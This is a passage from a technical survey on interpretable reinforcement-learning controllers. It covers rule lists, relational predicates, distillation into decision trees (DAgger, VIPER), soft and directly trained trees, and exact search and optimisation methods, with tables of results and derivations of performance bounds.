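| Acrobot | 6 | 12 | 85 | −84.7 | −84.3 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 2 | 20 | −201 | 221 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 12 | 300 | 155 | 221 |

Like a textbook controller, the nine-rule cart-pole list pushes the cart towards the side to which the pole is tipping. Its action matches the network's in about 90 per cent of test states, but small errors build up and the pole soon falls. Finer thresholds fix this but make the list more than three times as long.

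The lists are far shorter than the cell counts, B^(*d*−1), which for B = 12 are 1,728 on cart-pole and about 36 million on LunarLander. However, the LunarLander list agreed with its network on only about 78 per cent of states, so its 300 rules do not show how many a faithful list would need.

Ordinary trees outperformed the lists. On cart-pole, the lists scored 78.5 points lower than trees from CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm, and 76.2 points lower than trees from VIPER. They scored lower than both in all 15 seeds (separately trained networks). These gaps are averages over all six values of B, including the nine-rule list. The finest lists could have been at most about 20 points behind, because the highest possible return is 500. On Acrobot, the lists were 15.0 points behind CART and 14.0 behind VIPER.

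The lists' weaker results are more likely due to how the program built them than to the list format itself. The paper's explanation is that a list cannot share a test among several rules as a tree does, but by Rivest's result any tree has an equivalent list over the same tests, so the format cannot be the reason in principle. The program used a fixed grid of thresholds and rules of at most three tests, whereas CART could choose a new threshold at every branch. Garrido-Merchán tried moving the grid lines to the best split points for each feature taken alone, which lowered the cart-pole return by a further 47.6 points on average and raised the Acrobot return by 19.0. Poor placement of the grid lines is therefore an unlikely explanation. The remaining ones are the number of thresholds, the short rules and the one-rule-at-a-time search.

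### Tests about objects

A relational test checks the properties of objects and how they relate to one another. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (Murari, Veronese and Meli, 2026) gives a rule that amounts to "if X is a locked door, and the agent carries a key Z of the same colour, open X". X and Z are variables, so the rule covers every door and every key, whereas a threshold rule would have to name the position of each door. Statements such as "X is locked" or "Z has the same colour as X" are predicates, which are true or false once particular objects replace the variables.

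The gain is clearest when the task changes size. In the grid world DoorKey, an agent has to fetch a key, open a locked door and reach a goal in the far room. Garrido-Merchán trained 15 networks on 8×8 grids and extracted five students from each. One was an ordered list of relational rules in Prolog, a language for logic programs. Two trees used relational features of the same kind, and two used the row and column numbers of the agent and the objects. All of them then ran on other grid sizes without further training:

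| Controller | Median size | Return on 6×6 | Return on 8×8 | Return on 16×16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 12,038 weights | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 |
| Relational list | 9 rules | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 |
| Relational tree (CART) | 17 leaves | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| Relational tree (VIPER) | 14 leaves | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.979 |
| Coordinate tree (CART) | 359 leaves | 0 | 0.612 | 0 |
| Coordinate tree (VIPER) | 387 leaves | 0 | 0.505 | 0 |

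A test such as "the agent's column is at least 5" describes a different situation when the grid's size changes, so the coordinate trees failed completely. The relational trees transferred as well as the Prolog list, so the tests made the difference, not the choice between a tree and a logic program.

The list needs only nine rules because one of its tests is powerful. The first rule in the published list is "if there is a path to the goal, take the next step along it". To apply this rule, the program calls a hand-written predicate that searches the grid for a shortest path around walls and locked doors. The list agreed with the network on only about 91 per cent of states, compared with about 99 per cent for the relational trees, but it did as well on new grids because the search works at any size. Much of the controller's skill therefore comes from the search code, so anyone auditing the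 rules has to check that code too.

### Learning relational rules

Reinforcement learning researchers have worked with relational rules since the early 2000s. *Answer-Set-Programming-based Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2004 approach in which controllers were decision lists with probabilities, and two later systems, FOXCS and CARCASS, whose rules were written in Prolog. A simple way to get a relational rule is to take a concrete example and replace each object with a variable, so that "open door 5 with key 3" becomes a rule about any door and key. *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) does this with demonstrations and proves that, under certain conditions, the resulting rules work for any number of objects.

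More recent systems learn the rules by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. As *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains, an encoder turns the state into a set of logical statements. Candidate rules come from templates, each with a weight that training adjusts to raise the return. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach from NLRL, an early system, through NUDGE, which uses a neural network to guide the search for rules, to BlendRL, which combines rules with a neural controller. BlendRL takes each action with probability β × (the network's probability) + (1 − β) × (the rules' probability). Because β varies with the state, the rules describe the whole controller only in states where β is zero.

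Baugh and colleagues' layered network needs no templates. After training, their program deletes connections that have little or no effect on the controller's behaviour and rounds the remaining weights to −6, 0 or 6. In a unit that acts as an AND, a weight of 6 means that a statement must be true, −6 means that it must be false, and 0 means that it is ignored.

Learned rules can also be used only as training aids. Murari and colleagues induced DoorKey rules on an 8×8 grid with one key and used them to train networks on grids of up to 16×16 with four keys. One of their two methods raised the probability of the actions the rules recommended, by an amount that shrank to zero during training. This was the only method tested that came close to the best possible return on the largest task. But the finished controller is the network alone, so the rules may not describe it.

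### What makes a predicate true

A relational rule has no definite meaning until its predicates are grounded, which means defining when each one holds in the raw data. Shindo and colleagues show how much grounding can vary by comparing "left of" in three Atari games. In Kangaroo, "left of the ladder" is useful only if the player is also on the ladder's platform. In Seaquest, a player can be left of a diver at any depth. In Skiing, the player has to be left of the midpoint between two flags. Earlier systems, including BlendRL, needed people to write a separate definition for each game.

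GRAIL learns the definitions instead. For each predicate, a small neural network takes the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects and outputs a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Rewards alone are a poor guide, and Shindo and colleagues warn that nothing in training prevents "left" and "right" from being swapped. They therefore ask a language model to write a generic definition of each predicate as a short program, and they penalise the network for departing from it. A penalty that is too strong stops the predicate from adapting to the game, and one that is too weak may let it lose its ordinary meaning.

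The GRAIL experiments also had to separate two learning problems, because the system learns what the predicates mean only through the rules, but cannot identify useful rules until it has learned the predicates. The first stage fixed the weights of the rules, removed all enemies from the games and trained only the predicates. In this simplified setting, GRAIL matched or beat the hand-written definitions. It still started with a list of objects and their positions, which the experiments read from the game's memory, whereas a robot with a camera would have to find the objects first.

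Experts can also choose the vocabulary. Users of dtControl, a tool for building tree controllers, can supply their own formulas as tests. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to mobile phone networks. They say that rules over hundreds of raw measurements are valid, but that the people who run the network can't understand them. In their system, experts define concepts such as "target cell load" and list the measurements on which each may depend. Neural encoders then compute a value between 0 and 1 for each concept. If-then rules that use these concepts to hand phones from one cell to another kept 87 per cent of the original controller's reward. On a second task, dividing capacity among services, formulas kept 78 per cent.

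The names can still mislead, as with the driving system that labelled pedestrians as red lights. The encoder for "target cell load" uses the original controller's behaviour, rather than examples of busy and quiet cells, to learn how to combine its listed measurements, so a "high" load may not match an operator's idea of a busy cell.

Even when every feature is a familiar quantity, someone has to decide which ones the rules may use. Graf and Emami used a building simulator that outputs about 50 variables. They gave 26 of them to their neural controller but only four to their tree, so the tree could learn rules only about the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the current and future energy prices.

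At the other extreme, the system can invent its own predicates. Baugh and colleagues place an encoder in front of their rule network to turn complex observations, such as images, into predicates, and add a penalty that pushes each predicate's value towards true or false. However, an invented predicate need not match a concept that a person would recognise. To learn what it means, a reader has to examine the observations that make it true or analyse the encoder, which is itself a neural network.

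## Distilling a neural controller into a tree

Once the tests are chosen, a program has to arrange them into a tree and put an action at each leaf. The most common method, distillation, trains the tree (the "student") to imitate a neural controller (the "teacher") that already does the task well.

### Imitation with relabelling

The standard procedure is a loop:

1. Run the teacher and record every state together with the action it chose.
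2. Fit a tree to these pairs with an ordinary tree-learning program such as CART.
3. Run the tree and record the states it reaches.
4. Ask the teacher which action it would have taken in each of those states.
5. Add the newly labelled states to the old ones, fit a new tree to the whole collection, and go back to step 3.
6. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that does best in validation.

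Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced this loop as DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They designed it for any kind of learner and tested it on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. In the early rounds, the teacher can take control some of the time, because a poor first student may reach states that a better one never would.

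The loop needs a teacher that can label any state on request, which a network can do easily. The pilots whose logs produced the flight-simulator trees could hardly have labelled every odd position the autopilot got the aircraft into.

### Why the teacher's own states are not enough

Stopping after step 2 leaves a tree that is likely to make mistakes in states the teacher rarely visits. A good cart-pole teacher keeps the pole nearly upright, so its recordings contain almost no examples of what to do when the pole leans by 8 degrees. One wrong push by the tree can make the pole lean that far, and further mistakes are then likely.

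Suppose the student disagrees with the teacher in a fraction ε of the states the teacher visits, an episode lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Ross and colleagues showed that the student's extra cost over the episode can reach T²ε, and some tasks come close to this. The cost can grow this large because at each step the student has a chance of roughly ε of making its first mistake, after which it may go wrong at every remaining step. With 500 steps and an ε of 1 per cent, the formula gives 2,500, which is five times the largest possible loss.

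The bound can be tighter if ε is the disagreement in the states that the student visits. The student's loss relative to the teacher is then at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. To prove this, we compare a controller that runs the student for *t* steps and then the teacher with one that hands over a step later. The two differ in a single action, which loses at most u if student and teacher disagree and nothing if they agree. Summing these differences over all T steps gives uTε. If the teacher can always recover from a wrong push with a loss of 2, the loss in the example is at most 2 × 500 × 0.01 = 10. If a single wrong push can drop the pole for good, u may be as large as T, and the bound is no tighter than before.

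In Garrido-Merchán's LunarLander experiments, rule lists fitted only to the network's own states had returns between −467 and −240 and almost never landed, even though their agreement with the network on those states rose as the thresholds became finer. The finest list described earlier achieved its return of 155 because of relabelling. On Acrobot, relabelling made almost no difference, apparently because small errors do little harm in that task.

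### How VIPER weights states

DAgger gives equal weight to every disagreement between the tree and the neural controller, although most of them hardly matter. For example, the direction of a push matters when the pole is about to fall, but either direction works when it is upright and still.

VIPER, the 2018 method from which most later work on distilling controllers into trees descends, gives each state a weight:

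weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

VIPER weights each state s by V(s) − min_a Q(s, a), where V(s) is the return the teacher can expect from s, and Q(s, a) is the return to expect if the first action is a and the teacher continues from there. The weight is therefore the expected return lost by taking the worst action first. For example, if V is 400 in two cart-pole states, and the worst push leaves an expected return of 399 in one and 10 in the other, their weights are 1 and 390. In each round, VIPER draws a new training set from the collected states with probabilities proportional to these weights, so the second state turns up 390 times as often as the first. CART needs no changes. If the teacher outputs only action probabilities, VIPER uses their logarithms as Q values.

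Bastani and colleagues compared the two methods on the video game Pong, using positions and speeds instead of images. The table gives the size of the smallest tree that reached each return:

| Return (maximum 21) | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

They also give an example of how poorly agreement with the teacher can measure a student's performance. A controller starts in the middle of a corridor. A trapdoor just before the left end leads to a reward of, say, 30, and the right end gives 29.5. The teacher walks left and drops through the trapdoor. A student that always walks left disagrees with the teacher only in the state with the trapdoor but earns nothing, while one that always walks right disagrees in almost every state and earns 29.5.

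However, VIPER's own weights would not solve this example. Trying to go down where there is no trapdoor ends the episode with nothing, so the worst action loses the whole prize in every state between the two ends, and all those states get the same weight. The corresponding theorem relies on exactly how much value the student's action loses, whereas VIPER's weight doesn't depend on which wrong action the student takes. The guarantee also doesn't cover trees, because it requires a learner with a convex loss, which trees lack. Bastani and colleagues describe their use of CART as a heuristic.

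### What later work changed

The relabelling loop is still in use. *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026) uses one round of it to distil a controller for robot air hockey into other networks, adding 20,000 episodes played by the students to 20,000 played by the teacher. This teacher has a memory, so it can label a state only after following the student's episode from the start and updating its memory from the student's observations.

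In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) look for states where the teacher is close to switching actions. They calculate how much each feature contributed to each choice, group the states by these contributions into one cluster per action, and find a point between each pair of clusters. They then convert each point back into a state and label it with the teacher's action. In Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, this produces 36 labelled states for fitting the tree. That is very few for a whole game, and none of them comes from running the student. The tree's tests are no easier to read than the network, because they compare outputs of an image encoder with numbers such as 14,173.283.

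Better features can matter as much as better sampling. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, fitted CART trees to 100,000 recorded decisions by neural controllers for teams of drones. The trees matched the networks' decisions in 78.2 per cent of cases using only the 14 raw measurements, and in 97.9 per cent using 50 designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target. Each drone's tree still had about 1,800 leaves at depth 15.

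A tree's size also limits what it can copy. Ringer and Tokic allowed at most 1,024 leaves and got students about as good as their teachers on most tasks, but much worse on Half Cheetah and on Walker2D, a simulated walking robot. They suspect that the leaf limit caused the gap. This fits an earlier result in which a VIPER tree with 9,757 nodes, and so nearly five times as many leaves as that limit, had a return of 4,014 on Half Cheetah against its teacher's 4,189. These robots also have continuous actions, which constant leaves can only approximate. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) calls this mismatch a quantization error.

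*Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2026) chooses the weights differently. Its controller decides how far a Belgian offshore wind farm should depart from its planned output to reduce the charges it pays for forecast errors. The main students are additive models, which sum one curve per feature and one heat map per chosen pair of features. Two small trees serve as baselines. In one additive model, each recorded action counts for more if it led to a high return. A high return may only mean that conditions were good, so the method first subtracts what a simple price rule would have earned.

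| Student | Mean absolute error | R² | Cost (€ per MW per 15 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, depth 2 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 1.21 |
| Tree, depth 3 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Additive model chosen with experts | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| The same, weighted by return | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

R² is the share of the variation in the teacher's actions that the student reproduces. The teacher's cost was 0.21, and the wind farm's cost would have been 3.22 with no control. Weighting cut the cost by about 8 per cent without any visible change in fit. The difference between the two trees is larger. They have the same mean error, but one has a cost 60 per cent higher than the other, although the lower-cost tree does have the higher R².

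### A bound on the lost return

Garrido-Merchán proves a standard bound on how much return a student can lose if it agrees with its teacher in, for example, 99 per cent of states. The bound applies to discounted returns, in which a reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γ^*t*, with γ slightly below 1. The teacher in this proof always takes the network's most probable action. The student can be any controller that picks one definite action per state, so the result covers trees as well as the paper's rule lists.

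The proof uses the student's advantage function, A(s, a). This is the return gained by taking action a in state s and then following the student, compared with following the student from the start. It is negative if a is worse than the student's own choice. The argument has four steps:

1. Let the teacher control the first *t* steps and the student the rest, then extend the teacher's turn by one step at a time. Each extension changes the return by the advantage of one teacher action, discounted by γ^*t*. The changes add up to the whole gap between teacher and student, which therefore equals 1/(1−γ) times the average advantage of the teacher's actions over the states the teacher visits, with later visits discounted.
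2. Where the two agree, the advantage is zero, because the teacher's action is the student's own.
3. Where they disagree, the advantage is at most 2·R_max/(1−γ). If no single reward is larger than R_max in size, every return lies between −R_max/(1−γ) and R_max/(1−γ), and two returns cannot be further apart than that.
4. Disagreements make up a share ε of the visited states, so the average advantage is at most ε · 2·R_max/(1−γ). Multiplying by the 1/(1−γ) from the first step gives the bound.

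lost return ≤ 2·R_max·ε/(1−γ)²

With R_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 per cent, the bound is 2 × 0.01/0.0001 = 200. Returns in this setting always lie between −100 and 100, so the loss could not exceed 200 anyway. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, the student could disagree with the teacher in only one state in 20,000. High fidelity on the teacher's states therefore guarantees almost nothing about return when γ is close to 1.

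### Counting what each disagreement costs

The bound is loose because the third step assumes that every disagreement causes the largest possible loss. In July 2026 Garrido-Merchán published a tighter version that uses the actual advantages. It sums their magnitudes over the states where student and teacher disagree, weighting each by how often the teacher visits that state, and divides the total by 1−γ. A disagreement between two equally good actions therefore adds nothing to the bound.

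The test was a small key-and-door grid world much like DoorKey. It has 16,944 reachable states, few enough for a computer to calculate every return exactly. Reaching the goal earns 1, each step costs 0.01, and the best possible average return is 0.812. Fifteen networks trained until they almost always succeeded, and another fifteen stopped early. The students were short rule lists. For the lists from undertrained networks, a second program then tried adding, reordering and deleting rules, and kept a change only if the exact return rose. The figures are averages over the middle half of the fifteen seeds:

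| Teacher | Student | Disagreement | Older bound | Sharper bound | Actual difference in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | List | 5.0% | 994 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| Undertrained | List | 29.2% | 5,780 | 0.739 | 0.366 |
| Undertrained | Edited list | 31.5% | 6,240 | 0.573 | 0.573 |

For the fully trained teachers, the new bound was tighter by a median factor of about 13,700. It also equalled the true difference, because the student's action was at least as good as the teacher's at every state where they disagreed. The 0.073 is therefore a gain, but the bound ignores signs and would be the same for an equal loss. A one-sided version in the same paper counts only the disagreements where the teacher's action was better. It is zero here, so the student performs no worse than the teacher.

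The factor of 13,700 is less useful than it sounds, because calculating the advantages requires the exact transition probabilities and the student's value in every state, and with these one can calculate both returns directly instead of bounding their difference. The breakdown by state is more useful because it identifies the disagreements that lower the return. For a controller with continuous states, neither the list of states nor the exact values are normally available.

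The lists had an average return of 0.603 before editing. After editing, they reached the optimum in 14 of 15 seeds, though their disagreement with the teacher rose slightly. In three of the lists, the rule for walking to the key did not apply next to the door, so an agent without the key got stuck there. This fault was easy to see in the rules, and Claude, a language model, found it by reading them and proposed an extra rule without the restriction. All three lists then reached the optimum, though one needed a further rule.

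### A tree that outperformed its teacher

In a less artificial case, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a network to relieve overloaded lines in a simulated power grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. The network chooses among 219 actions, most of which reconnect equipment to a different busbar, a shared connection point within a substation. They recorded its actions only in states where some line was above 85 per cent of its limit, and fitted a tree with 100 leaves to these records once, without relabelling.

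Over 100 new episodes of up to three simulated weeks, the tree's mean reward was 5,584 and the network's was 4,530. The tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 episodes, and the network in 37. Dmitruka and Freivalds point out that the network had not finished learning and still chose partly at random, whereas the tree always chooses the same action in the same state. They also credit the focus on stressed states for the tree's advantage. Removing randomness is not enough by itself to improve performance. In the key-and-door task, the undertrained networks' average return fell from roughly 0.7 when they chose actions at random according to their probabilities to about 0.24 when they always took the most probable action.

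The result is a good reason to keep three questions apart.

The tree agrees only moderately with the teacher network. It picked the network's most probable action in 78.3 per cent of test states, but one of the network's top three actions in 99.9 per cent.

Agreement with the network is a poor guide to how well a tree performs. A random forest of 100 trees matched the network in only 63.3 per cent of states but had practically the same mean reward as the single tree, 5,581. The nine-rule cart-pole list, by contrast, usually agreed with its network but soon dropped the pole. Mean reward is also an incomplete measure. In one episode the tree lasted the full three weeks but briefly pushed a line above 120 per cent of its limit. The simulator allows short overloads, so the score stayed high, but a grid operator might not accept them.

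**Does the tree explain the teacher?** Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured the effect to find out what each controller relied on. The teacher network depended mostly on how heavily the lines were loaded, especially line 11. The tree depended mostly on which busbar each piece of equipment was connected to, and its first test concerns element 8. The two can still choose the same action most of the time if particular connections and loads tend to occur together in the recorded states.

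An operator who wants to know why the network reconfigured a substation would therefore get the wrong reason from the tree. If the same connections came up with unusual loads, the network might change its action while the tree might not. Shuffling is only a rough test of this, because it can create combinations of loads and connections that no real grid could have.

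## Training or synthesising the tree directly

*SPOT* points out that a small tree trained to imitate a network may use its few leaves to copy the network's choices in states that hardly affect the return, leaving too few for the states that do. Several methods therefore optimise the tree's own return instead of imitating a network. Others start from a controller that a program has already proved correct and look for a small tree that preserves that guarantee.

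### Soft tests

Gradient descent needs small parameter changes to have small effects on the output, but in an ordinary tree they usually have none. If a cart-pole tree tests θ > 0.05 and the pole's angle θ is 0.2, moving the threshold to 0.051 doesn't change the action, so the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the threshold moves, is zero. When the threshold crosses the pole's angle, the action jumps and the gradient doesn't exist.

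A soft tree avoids this by sending every state down both branches. The share that takes the "yes" branch is

μ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(β·x − φ)))

where x is the list of features, β holds one weight per feature, φ is the threshold and α is the steepness. The remaining 1 − μ takes the "no" branch. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the weight of its leaf, and the tree's output is the weighted average of all its leaves. A small change in φ now changes the output a little, so training has something to follow.

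Take a tree with a single test, whose leaves hold the forces +1 and −1. Its output is μ − (1 − μ), or 2μ − 1. For a state that lies 1 above the threshold, with a steepness of 1, μ is about 0.73 and the output about 0.46. The hardened rule outputs +1. The soft tree therefore pushes less than half as hard as the rule suggests, with a force that appears at neither leaf. A steeper test closes the gap:

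| Steepness | Soft output | Gap to the hard rule | Sensitivity to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.538 | 0.393 |
| 2 | 0.762 | 0.238 | 0.420 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.013 | 0.066 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |

The last column gives the size of the gradient. At a steepness of 10, this state has almost no influence on where the threshold goes, which is why training can't simply start with very steep tests. The gap also remains close to the threshold, since a state only 0.1 above it again gets an output of 0.46.

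When the actions are discrete, the leaves hold probabilities, and a soft tree's most probable action can differ from the one its hardened version selects. Suppose the root sends 60 per cent of a state's weight to "yes", and a second test sends 55 per cent of that to "yes", which leads to "push left". The other two leaves are "push right". The hardened tree follows the larger share at each test and selects "push left", but in the soft tree that leaf has a weight of only 0.33, while the two "push right" leaves total 0.67.

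### What hardening costs

Soft trees date from the 1990s, but Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) were the first to train them by reinforcement learning while the controller ran. Their paper, *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, recommends policy gradient methods, which adjust the action probabilities directly, over Q-learning, which estimates returns. In a four-state example, Q-learning's updates to the threshold fell to zero at five values, only one of them correct, while the policy gradient's updates did so at a single value very close to the correct one.

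To get readable rules, they harden the finished tree. Each test keeps only the feature with the largest weight, and its threshold is divided by that weight. Each leaf keeps only its most probable action. Dropping features can do more damage than removing the softness. For example, the soft test 0.6θ + 0.5ω > 0.03 becomes θ > 0.05. At θ = 0.1 and ω = −0.5 the sum is −0.19, so the soft test mostly returns no, while the hardened test returns yes. Making the soft test steeper would not remove this disagreement, because the two tests have different boundaries.

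Silva and colleagues measured the cost on four tasks. In one, two drones track spreading wildfires, and in another, three units hunt enemies in the video game StarCraft II. The table gives mean returns:

| Controller | Cart-pole | LunarLander | Wildfire | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree | 500 | 97.9 | −32.0 | 6.6 |
| Soft tree, hardened | 499.5 | −88 | −36.4 | 4.2 |
| Soft rule list | 500 | 84.5 | −32.3 | 11.3 |
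| Soft rule list, hardened | 414.4 | −78.4 | −39.8 | 0.7 |
| Network | 500 | 87.7 | −86.7 | 6.6 |
| Tree fitted to recorded actions | 66.3 | −280.9 | −67.9 | −3.0 |

Their claim that the hardened trees are competitive with the best network holds on cart-pole and the wildfire tasks, but not on LunarLander, where hardening lowered the tree's score by 186 points and left it far behind. The hardened trees beat the trees in the last row on every task, but those were a weak baseline, fitted once to recorded actions without relabelling.

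### Training the hard tree itself

SYMPOL, the method in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, chooses actions with an ordinary axis-aligned tree throughout training, never a soft tree. Each node stores a score and a threshold for every feature. To run the tree, SYMPOL picks the feature with the highest score at each node, computes the sigmoid of that feature's distance from its threshold, and rounds the result to 0 or 1.

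Rounding brings back the zero gradient, so SYMPOL uses a straight-through step: the program rounds when it runs the tree but ignores the rounding when it calculates gradients. In the one-test example, the sigmoid of 1 is 0.73, which rounds to 1, so the tree outputs +1. Suppose +1 was a poor action here, judging by the reward. The true gradient is zero, but the program uses the soft tree's value from the table, 0.393, and moves the threshold up a little. The output stays at +1 until repeated updates move the threshold past the state, and then it flips to −1. The same method works for the choice of feature. A feature's score can rise without changing the test until it becomes the highest, and then the test switches to that feature.

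The borrowed gradient comes from a different function than the one that runs, so following it isn't guaranteed to improve the tree. Training can also be unstable because changing the test at the root can send most states down a different branch. SYMPOL counters this by averaging each update over more experience as training proceeds, up to 128 times the initial amount. It also uses an ordinary neural network to estimate returns during training, but the finished controller doesn't include this network and so remains just as readable. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) sees the main advantage over CART as the ability of gradients to adjust all tests together, whereas CART fixes each test before considering the ones below it.

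The next table compares mean returns over 25 episodes, five from each of five training runs. In MountainCar, a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and in Pendulum, a motor swings up a rod. Both tasks have continuous actions, and each leaf of a SYMPOL tree holds one fixed action value.

| Controller | Mean nodes | Cart-pole | Acrobot | LunarLander | MountainCar | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
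| SYMPOL | 50.5 | 500 | −80 | −57 | 94 | −323 |
| Soft tree | not given | 500 | −77 | −124 | −4 | −310 |
| Soft tree, hardened | 16.5 | 128 | −205 | −221 | −10 | −1,343 |
| Distilled tree, depth 5 | 60.3 | 446 | −97 | −197 | 97 | −1,251 |
| Distilled tree, depth 8 | 291.6 | 476 | −75 | −150 | 96 | −854 |
| Network | none | 500 | −72 | 241 | 95 | −191 |

Here hardening ruined the cart-pole controller, whereas in the earlier experiments it had barely reduced performance. The size of the trees may be part of the reason. These soft trees had depth 7, so up to 128 leaves, while Silva and colleagues used at most 32. Each extra test is another place where hardening can send a state down the wrong branch.

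SYMPOL's clearest gains are on Pendulum and LunarLander, while distilled trees did about as well on Acrobot and MountainCar. The "information loss" it avoids is only the difference between the controller in training and the controller in use. A SYMPOL tree can still score well below a neural network, and on LunarLander it falls short by almost 300 points.

When the tree is trained directly, the reader sees the same rules that earned the return. In DistShift, a small grid world, an agent must get past lava to a goal that is always in the same corner. SYMPOL's tree solved the task, but its tests showed that the agent only kept an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall, and avoided stepping into lava. It had not learned to look for the goal. When the experimenters moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. So did the other controllers, but the problem had not been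 visible in their weights. A new tree trained with random positions did test for the goal, and it solved the altered levels.

### Searching with a simulator

For very small trees, a computer can try every candidate instead of using gradients. *In Search of Trees*, by Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, describes a method that needs only a deterministic simulator, not its equations. The user chooses a grid of thresholds, a maximum tree size and a list of starting states. The program then finds the tree that reaches the goal soonest, or keeps a pole up longest, and returns the smallest if several are equally good.

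The obstacle is the number of possible trees. With P possible tests and A actions, a tree of fixed shape with n tests can take Pⁿ × Aⁿ⁺¹ forms. Cart-pole has four features, so allowing 20 thresholds for each gives 80 possible tests. With two actions, a three-test tree has about 8 million forms, and a seven-test tree has about 5 × 10¹⁵.

Most of these trees behave exactly like one that the program has already run. Suppose it tries the test s ≥ 1, and the smallest value of s that passes during the run is 2.3. Raising the threshold to 2 would not change the test's result for any visited state, so the run would be identical, and the program can skip to s ≥ 3. This requires storing only one number per test and never discards a better tree. The program also abandons a run as soon as it can no longer beat the best one so far.

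| Task, trees of depth 2 | Starting states | Trees without skipping | Trees with skipping | Seconds without | Seconds with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 1 | 2.2 million | 49,000 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Cart-pole | 100 | 2.2 million | 88,000 | 7.5 | 1.3 |
| Pendulum | 1 | 845,000 | 126,000 | 13.8 | 3.2 |
| Pendulum | 100 | 845,000 | 205,000 | 131.4 | 23.9 |

At depth 3, going from 5 to 20 thresholds per feature raised the average search time on MountainCar from 6 seconds to over 7 minutes. On cart-pole, more thresholds sometimes made the search faster, because it could stop once it found a tree that balanced the pole for the full 10,000 steps.

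The search finds the best tree only for the chosen thresholds and starting states. A tree that keeps the pole up from 100 starts may still drop it from another. Unlike any training method, the search can also show that no tree of a given size using those thresholds keeps the pole up from all the chosen starts.

### Optimising over a known model

A solver can compare trees without running them if it has a complete, finite model of the system. The model must list all states and actions, the probability of every transition, and the rewards. Cart-pole has continuous states, so they would first have to be divided into a grid, and any guarantee would then apply to that grid approximation.

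OMDT, a method from 2023, writes the problem as a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. One set of variables records how often the controller uses each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Constraints on these frequencies make the flow out of each state equal the flow into it plus the chance of starting there. Yes-or-no variables describe the tree, including which feature each node tests, which leaf each state reaches and which action each leaf takes. Other constraints make each state use its leaf's action. The solver then looks for the tree with the highest return.

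The difficulty is that the balance equations tie all the states together, and each state adds more whole-number variables. SPOT breaks the problem into rounds. It calculates the value of every state under the current tree, V_old, and then looks for the tree that maximises

Σ w(s) × [expected reward + γ × expected V_old of the next state]

where the sum runs over all states, w(s) is the weight of state s, and both expectations assume the action that the new tree would take in s. Because V_old is fixed during a round, each state's term depends only on the tree. The solver can therefore branch on the tree's variables alone, and their number doesn't grow with the number of states. To rule out a group of trees quickly, it lets every state pick its own favourite tree from the group. If even this impossible combination scores below the best tree so far, the whole group can go.

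Each round finds the best tree for its own objective, if the solver finishes. *SPOT* proves that the rounds lead to an optimal controller, provided that some tree of the permitted size is as good as the best controller of any kind and every weight is positive. Often no small tree is that good, and the theorem then does not guarantee that the rounds will find the best small tree. The experiments also departed from the ideal procedure by limiting each round to five minutes and giving each part of the tree only a 50 per cent chance of being adjustable in a given round.

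With trees of depth 3 and an hour of computing, SPOT beat OMDT on five of nine models with 256 to 7,958 states and lost on the other four. Starting SPOT from a five-minute OMDT solution gave five wins, three losses and a tie. This raised the normalised return from 0.05 to 0.64 on a model of a FireWire connection protocol, but lowered it from 0.81 to 0.65 on a model of a tiger hunting an antelope.

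### Trees for a controller already proved correct

Some design tools produce controllers together with a proof. They divide the state space into a grid and compute a table that lists, for each cell, the actions guaranteed to keep the system within its limits. Such tables can have millions of rows, too many for a person to read or for a small embedded chip to store. *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) presents a program that turns these tables into trees.

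This tree has to match the table in every row. The proof relies on each listed action leading only to states that also have a row, so that a system that starts inside the table stays there. If the tree picks an unlisted action in even one state, the next state may have no row, and the proof no longer applies. A tree that is right in 99.99 per cent of rows can therefore still let the system fail, and may do so often if the closed loop keeps returning to a state where the tree is wrong. For this reason, dtControl keeps splitting until every leaf is free of error, whereas ordinary tree learning stops early to avoid fitting noise.

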